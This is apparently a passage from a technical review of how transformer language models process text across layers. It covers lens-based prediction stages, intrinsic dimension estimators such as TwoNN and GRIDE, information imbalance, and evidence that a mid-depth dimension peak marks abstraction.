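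This is the best evidence for a separate last stage, because it separates choosing an answer from setting the confidence in it. It also uses the logit lens near the output, where the lens is most reliable. However, it comes from multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick a letter, so we can learn little from it about ordinary text. Joshi and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream along which small changes improved calibration without reducing accuracy. They describe this as weak evidence that calibration is spread over several layers, so it may not all happen at the end.

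Calibration may not depend on suppression neurons either. Joshi and colleagues point to earlier work on "entropy neurons", which write into directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero. Just before applying that matrix, the model divides the state by its standard deviation. A large addition in one of these directions increases the standard deviation, so all the token scores shrink towards each other without changing order, and the model becomes less confident. These neurons have almost no direct effect on any particular token, so a count of neurons with strong effects on a few tokens would probably miss them.

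Cancelling earlier work may not be special to the last stage either. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2025) reports that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's additions to the residual stream in five of the seven major open models studied. If a layer routinely undoes part of what the previous one wrote, then removing obsolete features is a normal part of processing, and increased suppression near the output would differ only in degree. Counteracting a layer's addition isn't the same as lowering a token's score, though, so the finding is more relevant to feature deletion than to calibration.

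### Early guesses and later revisions

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) describe a different path to a prediction, which they call guess-then-refine. They argue that a model starts guessing at the first layer and revises the guess as it gathers context. They used the tuned lens instead of the logit lens to study GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on Wikipedia articles cut off at random points.

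The early guesses are mostly very common tokens, which are the best guesses when there is no information about the context. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens, which include "the", make up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but about a third of the final ones. Around 80% of those early common-token guesses change by the last layer, as do nearly all of the first layer's rare-token guesses.

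The logit lens, by contrast, ranks mostly rare tokens at the top in early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to decoding failure, because the logit lens greatly underestimates the probability of common tokens in those layers, while the tuned lens assigns them about the same average probability as the final layer does. The high early entropy used as evidence for the feature-engineering stage is therefore partly a product of the logit lens. The decline in entropy in later layers is more reliable, because the two lenses increasingly agree with depth.

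The tuned lens may have its own bias. It is trained to match the final output, so it could do fairly well on a layer with no useful information by always predicting common tokens. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained a lens with "the" given a thousandth of its usual weight. In early layers, "the" was still the second most common top prediction. This makes it less likely that the training procedure produced the early guesses of common tokens, though the test covered only one word.

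How long the revision takes depends on the token. For Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, the table gives the average layer at which the model's eventual output token first reaches the top of the ranking.

| Token | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 0.16 |
| Third token of a three-token fact | 12 | 0.38 |
| Fact that is a single token | 15 | 0.47 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | about 20 | 0.63 |
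| Second token of a three-token fact | 20 | 0.63 |
| First token of a three-token fact | 27 | 0.84 |

The figure for determiners overstates how much the model has computed by layer 5. If "the" is the default guess, it will rank first early whether or not the model has computed anything that supports it, and it will sometimes be correct. The facts are better evidence because their tokens are rarely default guesses. In "New York City", the model needs most of its layers to predict "New", but once "New York" is in the text, "City" is easy to predict.

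This spread makes it hard to infer stages from averaged curves. Suppose the model's prediction for every token changed abruptly from a vague guess to its final form, at layer 5 for some tokens and at layer 12, 20 or 27 for others. The average KL divergence would still decline gradually, and where it started to fall would depend on the mixture of tokens in the text. A steady decline from mid-depth therefore cannot show that the model starts predicting there on every token, or that it has a separate last stage on any of them.

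However, Gupta and colleagues found a fairly sharp change when models answer multiple-choice questions. The available options rise to the top of the ranking within the first half of the layers, and the model chooses between them in the second half. To test this without a lens, they copied the state at the answer position while the model judged whether a film review was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question. The model still answered A, B, C or D after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a later one.

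This is because an early insertion leaves enough layers for attention to fetch the MMLU options from the rest of the prompt, and a late one does not. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer where all the valid options first appeared at the top of the tuned lens's predictions. In Llama3-8B, the lens-based estimate was too late because words that weren't options, such as "neutral", were also near the top.

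Guess-then-refine therefore supports a change in what the layers do around mid-depth, at least when the options are fixed, but it does not clearly separate the last two stages. Its second phase runs from mid-depth to the output and includes both the choice of answer and any correction of confidence. The Phi-2 results would fit inside that phase as a late adjustment. They show that a model can choose an answer first and calibrate its confidence afterward, but not that it reserves the same layers for calibration on every token.

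### Differences between model families

The families are most similar in where these features occur. Prediction neurons appear from about the middle layers, suppression neurons overtake them near the end, and MLP additions are largest in the final layers. The amounts differ severalfold, as the Phi models show, and the curves also differ in shape. KL divergence falls more steeply and smoothly in GPT-2 and Phi than in Pythia, and the late rise in entropy appears mainly in Pythia.

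Models also differ in how much the order of their last layers matters. When Lad and colleagues swapped the final two layers, some models produced very high-entropy predictions, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their original ones. In most models, attention contributes less relative to the MLPs towards the output, but GPT-2 has a spike of attention in its final layers. Lad and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-2 uses the same weights for the embedding and the output matrix, which forces the start and end of the model to share coordinates.

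In the second half of Pythia 1.4B, attention heads become more sensitive to their position, and their outputs become nearly unrelated to those of heads in neighbouring layers, whereas in GPT-2 XL the heads become increasingly redundant. GPT-2 XL has twice as many layers, so it may be able to make its prediction in smaller steps. It was also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and it runs attention before the MLP rather than alongside it. Lad and colleagues could not tell which of these differences is responsible.

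## How intrinsic dimension is estimated

Several kinds of measurement provide evidence for the four stages, but the case for an abstraction phase depends mainly on one, the intrinsic dimension of the states at each layer. Estimating it requires only the distances between states, without labels or training.

Each point is the last-token vector of one text at a given layer. Cheng and colleagues took 50,000 sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three text collections and worked with batches of 10,000. For Llama-3-8B, a batch gives 10,000 points at each layer, each with 4,096 coordinates. The distance between two points is the straight-line distance.

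### Two neighbours per point

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, the simplest estimator in this literature. TwoNN uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and second nearest, r₂. It assumes that points are spread evenly over the small region containing these neighbours.

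A ball centred on one data point that just reaches the second-nearest neighbour contains the nearest neighbour. If points are spread evenly, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The chance that it falls within a smaller ball with the same centre therefore equals the smaller ball's share of the volume. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, where d is the dimension, so halving the radius leaves a quarter of the volume in two dimensions, an eighth in three and 1/1,024 in ten.

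Let μ be the ratio r₂/r₁. It exceeds some number m when the first neighbour lies within r₂/m of the centre, so

P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ

The ratio of a point's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours follows a Pareto law whose exponent, d, is the intrinsic dimension. In two dimensions, about a quarter of points should have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, compared with about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The law does not depend on the density of the points, so a researcher can pool ratios from crowded and sparse regions.

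The law also means that the natural logarithm of μ has an average of 1/d. Turning this around gives the estimate for N points:

d = N / Σ log μᵢ

Suppose four points have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.02 and 1.08. Their logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.020 and 0.077, which add up to 0.241, and 4/0.241 is about 16.6.

Four points are far too few for a reliable estimate, because one unusual ratio can change the result substantially. If the third ratio were 1.20 instead of 1.02, the estimate would drop from 16.6 to 9.9. The formula also tends to overestimate the dimension in small samples. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) corrects this by replacing N with N − 1, which lowers the original estimate to 12.5. Its method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5 to 36 for the same four ratios. With 10,000 points, the correction makes little difference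 and the interval shrinks to about 2% either side of the estimate, provided that the method's assumptions hold.

Facco and colleagues used the same law but fitted it differently. They sorted the ratios, computed the fraction F below each value, and plotted −log(1 − F) against log μ. The points should fall on a straight line through the origin with slope d. They left the largest 10% of ratios out of the fit because a few outliers can change the line's slope. In a test with 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the estimated dimension was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the top tenth. For a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the estimate was 2.01 either way.

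This trimming works with the line fit because F still counts the omitted points. But applying the N/Σ log μ formula after discarding the largest tenth of the ratios would overestimate the dimension by about a third.

Identical points also need attention, because they make r₁ zero and the ratio undefined. They occur at the embedding layer of language models that don't add a position vector to the embedding, where all texts ending in "the" have the same last-token vector.

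### Looking further out

TwoNN uses only each point's nearest neighbours, and at that scale small random variations can hide the data's larger shape. Facco and colleagues simulated this with 50,000 points on a flat plane, each moved slightly in 20 other directions. The estimate was too high on the full set, but it settled at 2 when they kept only about 1,000 points, because neighbours were then further apart than the width of the noise.

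Discarding most of the data makes the estimate less certain, so Denti and colleagues developed GRIDE, the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator. It keeps every point but compares the distances to more remote neighbours, usually the k-th and the 2k-th. The number k is the neighbourhood scale. (Papers differ on this: Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, use k for the more distant of the two, so their k = 128 is k = 64 here.)

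The idea is easiest to see for large k. A ball that reaches the 2k-th neighbour holds about twice as many points as one that reaches the k-th. If the density is even, it also has about twice the volume, so

(r₂ₖ/rₖ)ᵈ ≈ 2, and d ≈ log 2 / log(r₂ₖ/rₖ)

If the more distant neighbour is typically 1.072 times as far away, the dimension is about 10. GRIDE itself uses the exact probability density of the ratio μ = r₂ₖ/rₖ:

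f(μ) = d (μᵈ − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ / [B(k,k) μ^(d(2k−1)+1)]

Here B(k,k) is a constant that makes the total probability one. The estimate of d is the value that makes the observed ratios most likely. A numerical search finds it quickly because the likelihood has only one peak. When k is 1, the density reduces to the one for TwoNN.

Denti and colleagues tested both methods on 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions, with random noise added to every coordinate. The correct intrinsic dimension is 1, as for any curve.

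| Method | Points used | Neighbours compared | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 5,000 | 1st and 2nd | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
| TwoNN | 50 | 1st and 2nd | 3.54 | 2.68 to 4.68 |
| TwoNN | 5 | 1st and 2nd | 1.71 | 0.69 to 4.37 |
| GRIDE | 5,000 | 2nd and 4th | 3.01 | 2.95 to 3.07 |
| GRIDE | 5,000 | 100th and 200th | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
| GRIDE | 5,000 | 250th and 500th | 1.56 | 1.56 to 1.56 |
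| GRIDE | 5,000 | 750th and 1,500th | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

GRIDE reaches the correct intrinsic dimension with much less uncertainty, but most of its narrow intervals don't contain that value. The intervals account only for random variation in which points were sampled, not for the choice of scale, which here changes the estimate by a factor of three.

### Choosing the scale

Larger neighbourhoods can also make estimates less accurate. Denti and colleagues also drew 10,000 points evenly, without noise, from cubes of two to ten dimensions. The estimates fell as the neighbourhoods grew, and approached 1 when the neighbourhoods included nearly the whole dataset. Curvature can instead raise the estimate. For example, a neighbourhood that spans several turns of a rolled-up sheet looks three-dimensional, although the sheet is two-dimensional.

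The usual solution is to plot the estimated dimension against k and look for a plateau, a range over which the estimate barely changes. A falling estimate is not enough to choose k, because the fall could come from moving past the scale of the noise or from reaching the edges of the cloud. In the spiral table, the estimate is still falling at the last row, and we know to stop there only because we already know the true dimension. Cheng and colleagues made this plot for every combination of model, text collection and layer, and picked a k on the plateau by eye. They report that their estimates were robust to changes in scale.

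When an estimate stays stable as k increases, the range of distances it covers can still be small. If the density is even, the distance to the k-th neighbour grows roughly as k^(1/d), so going from the first neighbour to the 512th increases the distance about 23 times in two dimensions but less than twice in ten. A stable estimate is therefore weaker evidence in high-dimensional data.

Some datasets have no plateau. Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, found none in two collections of handwritten digits with an estimator that, like GRIDE, can work at different scales. Their alternative expands a separate neighbourhood around each point, one neighbour at a time, until a statistical test detects a change in density. The test needs the dimension to compute volumes, so the method starts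 from the TwoNN estimate, then alternates between choosing neighbourhoods and re-estimating the dimension until the estimate settles, usually within five rounds. For one of the collections, MNIST, the estimate dropped from 15.2 to 13.5. With this method, the researcher doesn't have to choose a scale by eye but still has to decide how sensitive the test should be.

With language data, estimates at different scales can also measure different real properties of the same layer. Osman and colleagues built sets of 10,000 texts that each ended in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns. In a set with 100 nouns and 100 texts per noun, states for the same noun tend to cluster, so a text's 32nd and 64th neighbours usually end in the same noun. The estimate then describes how one word's state varies with context. Only 99 other texts share a given text's noun, so its 128th and 256th neighbours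 have to include texts ending in other nouns, and the estimate then describes how nouns differ from each other.

### What the estimators assume

TwoNN and GRIDE give a number for any cloud of distinct points. To interpret that number as the cloud's dimension, a researcher has to accept several assumptions:

- **Locally uniform density.** Points must be spread evenly around each point, out to the second neighbour for TwoNN and the 2k-th for GRIDE. The density can differ between distant parts of the cloud.
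- **Enough samples.** Neighbours must be close enough for the cloud to look flat and even between them.
- **Independent points.** The formulas treat each point's ratio as a separate piece of evidence.

The number of samples needed grows quickly with dimension. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes four times as many points in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the GRIDE paper, therefore recommends reading estimates in high dimensions as lower bounds. *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data* (Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo, 2019) calls all the estimators then available unreliable when data are locally too sparse.

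The independence assumption is never exactly true, because nearby points share neighbours and therefore some distances. This seemed to cause a small bias at the smallest scales in simulations by Denti and colleagues. Comparing only two distances per point helps, because an estimator that used every distance up to the 2k-th would reuse many more.

Both methods also assume that the cloud has the same dimension throughout. If half the points lie in a 5-dimensional region and half in a 20-dimensional one, the average log ratio is (1/5 + 1/20)/2, or 0.125, and TwoNN estimates a dimension of 8 rather than the midpoint of 12.5. The lower-dimensional half counts for more because its ratios are larger.

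Simulated data can easily be made to satisfy these assumptions, and its true dimension is known. The states of a language model may not satisfy them, and some evidence suggests that common estimators do not track the true dimension of neural representations.

### Counting straight directions

Linear measures, such as the one in Kim's survey, count straight directions instead. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the previous ones. Each direction has an eigenvalue λ, the variance of the points along it. The simplest measure is the number of directions needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance, such as 90%. Reconstructing the points from only those directions would lose the remaining variance.

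The result depends on the chosen share, so many researchers prefer a measure without a cut-off. The effective rank treats the eigenvalues as a probability distribution and uses its entropy:

pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλ

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is D. If the nonzero eigenvalues are unequal, it falls between 1 and the number of them. Some researchers compute it from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of these eigenvalues. That generally gives a higher number, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

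The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², is a similar soft count that gives less weight to small eigenvalues. The table compares these measures on simple shapes.

| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Components for 90% of variance | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle (the outline only) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Circle stretched to four times its width | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
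| Filled disc | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The circle is one-dimensional, like the bent wire, but PCA needs two components because no straight line comes close to containing it. The linear measures can't distinguish the circle from the filled disc, although a point on the disc can move in one more direction. Stretching the circle changes all three linear measures but leaves its intrinsic dimension at one.

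Linear measures such as effective rank may be more useful than intrinsic dimension (ID) for predicting what information a linear probe can extract, because the probe also works along straight directions. But a layer could bend a low-dimensional cloud of points into many new directions, which would raise the effective rank and leave the ID unchanged. The ID and effective-rank profiles of the same model can therefore peak at different layers even if both are accurate.

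Linear measures have sampling problems too. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the participation ratio is too low in small samples. Under simplifying assumptions, they find that

1/measured ≈ 1/true + 1/P + 1/Q

where P is the number of inputs and Q the number of coordinates sampled from a larger population. If a researcher records all of a layer's coordinates, the last term drops out. A true participation ratio of 500 would then measure about 333 with 1,000 texts and about 476 with 10,000. Chun and colleagues derive a corrected version that largely removes this bias. They also describe TwoNN as unaffected by sample size, which is too generous, since Facco and colleagues' noisy plane gave different answers for different numbers of points.

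### Information imbalance

Intrinsic dimension describes one layer at a time, so two layers could both have an intrinsic dimension of 10 and still arrange the same texts differently. To compare arrangements, Cheng and colleagues used information imbalance, a measure from *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021). It tests whether texts that are nearest neighbours in one layer are also close in another.

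For each text i, find its nearest neighbour j in layer A. Then rank all the other texts by their distance from i in layer B, and note the rank of j. The information imbalance from A to B is

Δ(A→B) = (2/N²) Σ rank of j from i in B

where the sum covers each of the N texts with its nearest neighbour in A. This equals the average rank multiplied by 2/N. If the neighbours always match, every rank is 1 and Δ is 2/N, which is close to 0 in a large sample. If A has no bearing on B, the average rank is N/2 and Δ is about 1.

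For example, three texts, P, Q and R, might lie along a line at 0, 1 and 3 in layer A and at 0, 2 and 3 in layer B. In A, the nearest neighbour of both P and R is Q, and the nearest neighbour of Q is P. In B, Q is still the nearest neighbour of P and R, so those two ranks are 1. But Q is now closer to R than to P, so P has rank 2 among Q's neighbours. The ranks add up to 4, and Δ(A→B) is 2/9 × 4, or 0.89. With so few points, Δ can range only from 0.67, for perfect agreement, to 1.33.

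The measure can differ between the two directions, but three points are too few to show this. Each point has only two possible neighbours, so a mismatch gives a rank of 2 in both directions. Four towns are enough to show the difference. P, Q and R lie on an east–west road at 0, 4 and 10 km, and S lies 20 km north of a point on the road 1 km east of P. A is the full map, and B is the east–west position alone.

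| Town | Nearest on the map | Its rank by east–west position | Nearest by east–west position | Its rank on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | 2 | S | 3 |
| Q | P | 2 | S | 3 |
| R | Q | 1 | Q | 1 |
| S | P | 1 | P | 1 |

The ranks add up to 6 from the map to the east–west position and to 8 in the other direction, so Δ(A→B) is 0.75 and Δ(B→A) is 1. Towns that are close on the map must also be close in east–west position, but towns with nearly the same east–west position can be far apart. Similarly, a layer that arranges texts by both topic and grammar could predict the neighbours in a layer that arranges them by topic alone, but prediction in the other direction would be poor.

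CKA gives the same score in both directions, so it can't detect a one-way relationship. Information imbalance also depends only on ranks, so it can compare layers with different widths or typical distances. Cheng and colleagues tried three alternatives, and only linear CKA produced interpretable results, which broadly agreed with those from information imbalance. The Python package *DADApy* (2022) computes both GRIDE and information imbalance, so a reader with a table of states for each layer can repeat these measurements without writing the estimators.

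## The case that a dimension peak marks where abstract representations form

Much of the interest in intrinsic dimension profiles goes back to work on image classification. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers and found that the estimate usually rises over the early layers, peaks and then falls towards the output. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120, at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4. Cheng and colleagues based their argument for an abstraction phase on a similar curve in language models.

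### The hump in image classifiers

The hump comes from training. Ansuini and colleagues found a nearly flat profile in a VGG-16 network with random weights. Training raised the ID of the middle layers and lowered that of the last hidden layer. Networks with a lower ID in that last layer made fewer mistakes on new images (r = 0.94). That ID was about 12 in ResNet-152 and about 25 in AlexNet, the least accurate of the 14 networks tested. The pattern did not show up with PCA, which gave a profile of much the same shape before and after training.

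In image classifiers, the fall in dimension is a better sign of abstraction than the peak. A classifier identifies a picture of a dog by discarding everything about it except that it shows a dog, so the representations in its last layers have few dimensions.

Estimated intrinsic dimension (ID) can rise without a network building anything abstract. Ansuini and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, and its ID profile had no initial rise. They then brightened every image by a random amount, which stretched the cloud of images along one direction and cut the ID of the input from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these images still classified about 98% of new ones correctly, but its ID now rose and then fell across the layers. The early layers had apparently removed the differences in brightness, which let the other differences between images show up in the estimate.

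A peak in estimated dimension may not mean that the true dimension has risen. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) cites a proof that layers which stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor cannot increase the dimension of their input, although nearest-neighbour estimates of it can still rise.

### Five language models

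Cheng and colleagues studied OPT-6.7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. All five have 32 layers, but they differ in training data, how they encode word position, and the design of their MLPs and attention. The inputs were 20-word sequences from BookCorpus (novels), the Pile and WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles), and they could stop mid-sentence.

The profiles of four models have a peak that starts around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak comes later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. Most of the models also have a second, lower peak near the output. In OLMo the second peak is as high as the first, which makes it harder to treat the first as the main peak. Cheng and colleagues did not analyze the second peak further.

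The choice of text affects the height of the peak much more than its position. All five models had lower peaks on BookCorpus than on the other two collections, but the peaks began at nearly the same layer. Cheng and colleagues suggest the peaks were lower because BookCorpus, which consists of lower-cased novels, is less like the models' training data. They also repeated the Pile measurements on Pythia and OPT with sequences of 128 words instead of 20 and got very similar results.

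Cheng and colleagues defined the peak as ending at the first inflection point after the maximum, where the falling curve stops getting steeper, and starting at about the same height on the way up. This range includes part of the descent, so something that happens "within the peak" may happen while the dimension is already falling.

### Shuffled text and early training

If the peak reflects language processing, it should shrink when there is no language to process. Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the words in each collection, cut the result into new 20-word sequences and measured the profiles again. The ID stayed low in every layer. This makes sense if the estimate depends on what the model can extract from the text, because the last word of a jumbled sequence has no grammatical role and no coherent context for attention to draw on. The result would be surprising if ID measured how varied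 the input is, since random word strings are more varied than sentences.

Shuffled text is a good control because it keeps the words and their frequencies the same. However, Cheng and colleagues chose the neighbourhood scale, k, separately for ordinary and shuffled text, and the values sometimes differ a lot. For Llama on BookCorpus, k was 32 for ordinary text and 128 for shuffled text. They showed that doubling or halving k barely changes the profiles for ordinary text, so the scale is unlikely to explain the entire gap, but using the same k for both would have been a cleaner comparison.

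EleutherAI released copies of its Pythia model saved at many points in training. In the early copies, the intrinsic dimension (ID) is low and its curve across the layers has little shape. As training continues, the ID grows in all layers and the peak becomes more pronounced, up to the final copy at step 143,000. The model therefore learns the shape of the curve, as image classifiers do.

Together, the two controls show that the peak requires a trained model and coherent text. Almost any useful processing of language would require both, so the controls don't show that the processing at the peak is abstract.

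### What the peak layers have discarded

Cheng and colleagues used information imbalance to compare each layer with the first. The imbalance was highest around the ID peak, which means that texts with similar states at the peak tend to have dissimilar states at the first layer. States at the first layer contain little information from context, so a text's nearest neighbours there are probably texts that end in the same word. At the peak, two texts that end in "bank" need not be close together, and a text about a river bank may be closer to one that ends in "shore".

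For each layer, the researchers also counted how many later layers' neighbours it could predict well (information imbalance of 0.1 or less). This count dips at the peak. Peak layers predict each other's neighbours but not those of later layers, which suggests that the arrangement of texts changes again after the peak. Peak layers of different models also tend to predict each other's neighbours.

### What probes find at the peak

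To find out what the states contain, Cheng and colleagues trained probes on five tasks from an existing set of ten.

| Task | What the probe has to work out | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence Length | Which of five length ranges the sentence falls in | Surface |
| Word Content | Which of 1,000 listed words it contains | Surface |
| Bigram Shift | Whether two neighbouring words have traded places ("The upset noise the neighbours") | Grammar |
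| Coordination Inversion | Whether two joined clauses have traded places ("Then the sun came out, but at first it rained") | Meaning |
| Odd Man Out | Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb ("The river burst its opinions") | Meaning |

The probes were small MLPs with 200 hidden units rather than linear probes, so they could also detect information that isn't encoded linearly. A more flexible probe can learn more of the task on its own, but these probes scored at chance with shuffled labels, so they were not simply memorizing examples.

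Accuracy on Sentence Length starts to drop sharply at or just before the start of the peak. Accuracy on Word Content drops after the first few layers and tends to recover after the peak, perhaps because the model is preparing to output a specific word. On the other three tasks, accuracy rises and levels off within the peak, with some variation between tasks and models.

Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they used linear probes on two practical tasks, telling positive film reviews from negative ones and toxic comments from harmless ones. In all five models, accuracy reached its plateau within the peak and stayed high in later layers.

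In four of the models, the peak comes at similar layers, about a third of the way up, so anything else that happens at that depth would coincide with it. In OPT, the peak comes about ten layers later, and so do the changes in the probe results. Probes can recover sentence length fairly easily until the peak begins, and their accuracy on grammar and meaning takes longer to level off. This is good evidence, though from only one model, that the peak and the changes in the probe results shift together, rather than each just happening to occur at a fixed depth.

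Cheng and colleagues left out five of the ten tasks. Probes for tense, subject number and object number did very well at every layer, and the researchers suspected that the probes were exploiting accidental patterns in the data. The other two tasks, about sentence structure, gave results that were hard to interpret. These are reasonable grounds for exclusion, but if the high scores on tense and number were genuine, the model would have some grammatical information well before the peak, and the peak could only mark where more demanding kinds appear.

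Probe performance stays level after the peak, even in later layers where the ID is much lower, so a model doesn't need a high dimension to hold information about grammar and meaning. The results support the narrower claim that this information first becomes fully available around the peak, which is what Cheng and colleagues mean by the first full abstraction of the input.

### Do better models peak earlier?

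If the peak marks the end of the model's analysis of the text, an early peak should improve prediction, because it leaves more layers for working out the next word. Cheng and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's profile with its average surprisal on each of the three text collections. Surprisal is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so lower surprisal means better prediction.

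Spearman's ρ measures how well two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. Models with earlier peaks had lower surprisal (ρ = 0.65, p = 0.01). Models with higher peaks also tended to have lower surprisal, but this correlation was weaker and was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (ρ = −0.46, p = 0.09).

Both correlations use 15 points, but these come from only five models, each measured on three collections. A p-value calculated from 15 points assumes that they are independent. The points for the start of the peak clearly aren't, because each model's peak started at nearly the same place on all three collections, so the analysis is closer to a comparison of five models. With five models, a correlation of 0.7 or more in either direction would occur by chance 23% of the time, and only a perfect match between the two rankings would have a p-value below 0.05.

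OPT may also have a large influence, since it is the oldest of the five models and the only one with a late peak. It differs from the others in many ways that could affect how well it predicts text. All the models had lower peaks on BookCorpus, and if they also predicted it less well, part of the correlation with peak height would reflect differences between texts rather than between models.

The idea that better models peak earlier is therefore plausible but largely untested. A better test would compare many models with the same design and training data, because OPT and Llama differ in other ways that could also affect how early the peak comes.

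### Brain recordings

Language models can help predict brain activity. Researchers record a person's brain activity while the person listens to a story, feed the same words to a model, and fit a linear map from one layer's states to the activity in each small brain region, or voxel. The layer's encoding performance is how well this map predicts new recordings. Middle layers usually perform best, and until recently there was no good explanation for why.

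Cheng and Antonello (2024) proposed in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* that the middle layers best predict fMRI responses because they have the highest dimension. They used recordings of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcasts, together with three OPT models and Pythia-6.9B. They estimated intrinsic dimension (ID) on separate text, using 20-word sequences from the Pile. Across the layers of the OPT models, ID (adjusted for hidden width) correlated with encoding performance at 0.85. The table shows the average correlation over voxels within each model, for ID and for two linear measures of dimension.

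| Measure | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension (GRIDE) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Components for 99% of variance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The relationship was strong in brain areas associated with higher-level language processing and weak in the primary auditory cortex, which handles basic properties of sound. One would expect this if the peak layers represent something more abstract than individual words.

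Cheng and Antonello also tested whether next-word prediction could explain the match with the brain. They used a version of the tuned lens to measure how well each layer predicts the next token. In OPT-1.3B, layer 17 of 24 predicted brain activity best. Later layers rapidly got better at predicting the next token and worse at predicting brain activity. In Pythia the change was more gradual. Cheng and Antonello concluded that the model first builds up a representation of the text and then turns it into a prediction. This transition resembles the boundary that Lad and colleagues drew between feature engineering and prediction ensembling, and the evidence for it doesn't rely on the logit lens.

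High correlations are easy to get here, however. Intrinsic dimension (ID) and encoding performance both rise and then fall with depth, and two smooth curves that peak at roughly the same depth will correlate strongly whatever the cause. Neighbouring layers also have similar states, so a model with 24 layers provides far fewer than 24 independent observations. The correlation of 0.94 between ID and encoding performance over Pythia's training is also easy to get, because both grow as the model improves. The fact that both curves peak at layer 13 by the end of training is stronger evidence, because they could easily have peaked at different layers.

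Even if the link between intrinsic dimension and predictions of brain activity is real, it may not be about abstraction. A state that varies in more independent ways gives a linear map more features to use, which could improve the predictions even if the extra variation had nothing to do with meaning. The link also doesn't seem specific to intrinsic dimension, since counting principal components worked about as well.

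### Nested, embedded and ambiguous sentences

Ordinary text varies in many ways at once, so it can't show which properties of a sentence raise the ID. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built pairs of sentences that differ in one kind of complexity and compared their ID profiles in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They estimated the ID by applying TwoNN to the state of the last token.

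The first step was to repeat the earlier measurements on 100-word passages from Wikipedia. Intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers of all six models, including Gemma and Qwen models that Cheng and colleagues had not studied. Probes for grammar and meaning again tended to be most accurate within the peak, although the results were noisy. The replication is not fully independent, because Emily Cheng and Marco Baroni worked on both papers.

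The table gives an example of each contrast.

| Simpler sentence | More complex sentence | Where the complex version has a higher ID |
|---|---|---|
| Four clauses joined by "and": "Ann is muttering and the judge is doubting and …" | The same clauses nested with "that": "Ann is muttering that the judge is doubting that …" | From around the peak onwards |
| "The judges thanked the bakers that were singing" | "The bakers that the judges thanked were singing" | Mostly before the peak |
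| "The son of the woman who gave birth felt cold" | "The friend of the woman who gave birth felt cold" | Slightly higher at most depths |

In the last pair, only the second sentence is ambiguous, because either the friend or the woman could have given birth.

The nested clauses provide the best support for the abstraction view. The two versions contain almost the same words in the same order, but "that" makes each clause part of the one before it. A model has to track structure to represent this nesting. The ID curves for the two versions overlap in the early layers and separate during the peak or just before it, except in Qwen, where they separate much earlier. The gap is clear for sentences with four clauses, weaker for three and small or absent for two.

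Information imbalance supports the same conclusion. In five of the six models, the states of the nested sentences predict the neighbours of the flat ones better than the reverse, starting around the peak. Baroni and colleagues explain this by the sentences' meaning. The nested sentence "Ann is muttering that the judge is doubting" conveys roughly what the flat version with "and" does, and also what Ann is muttering.

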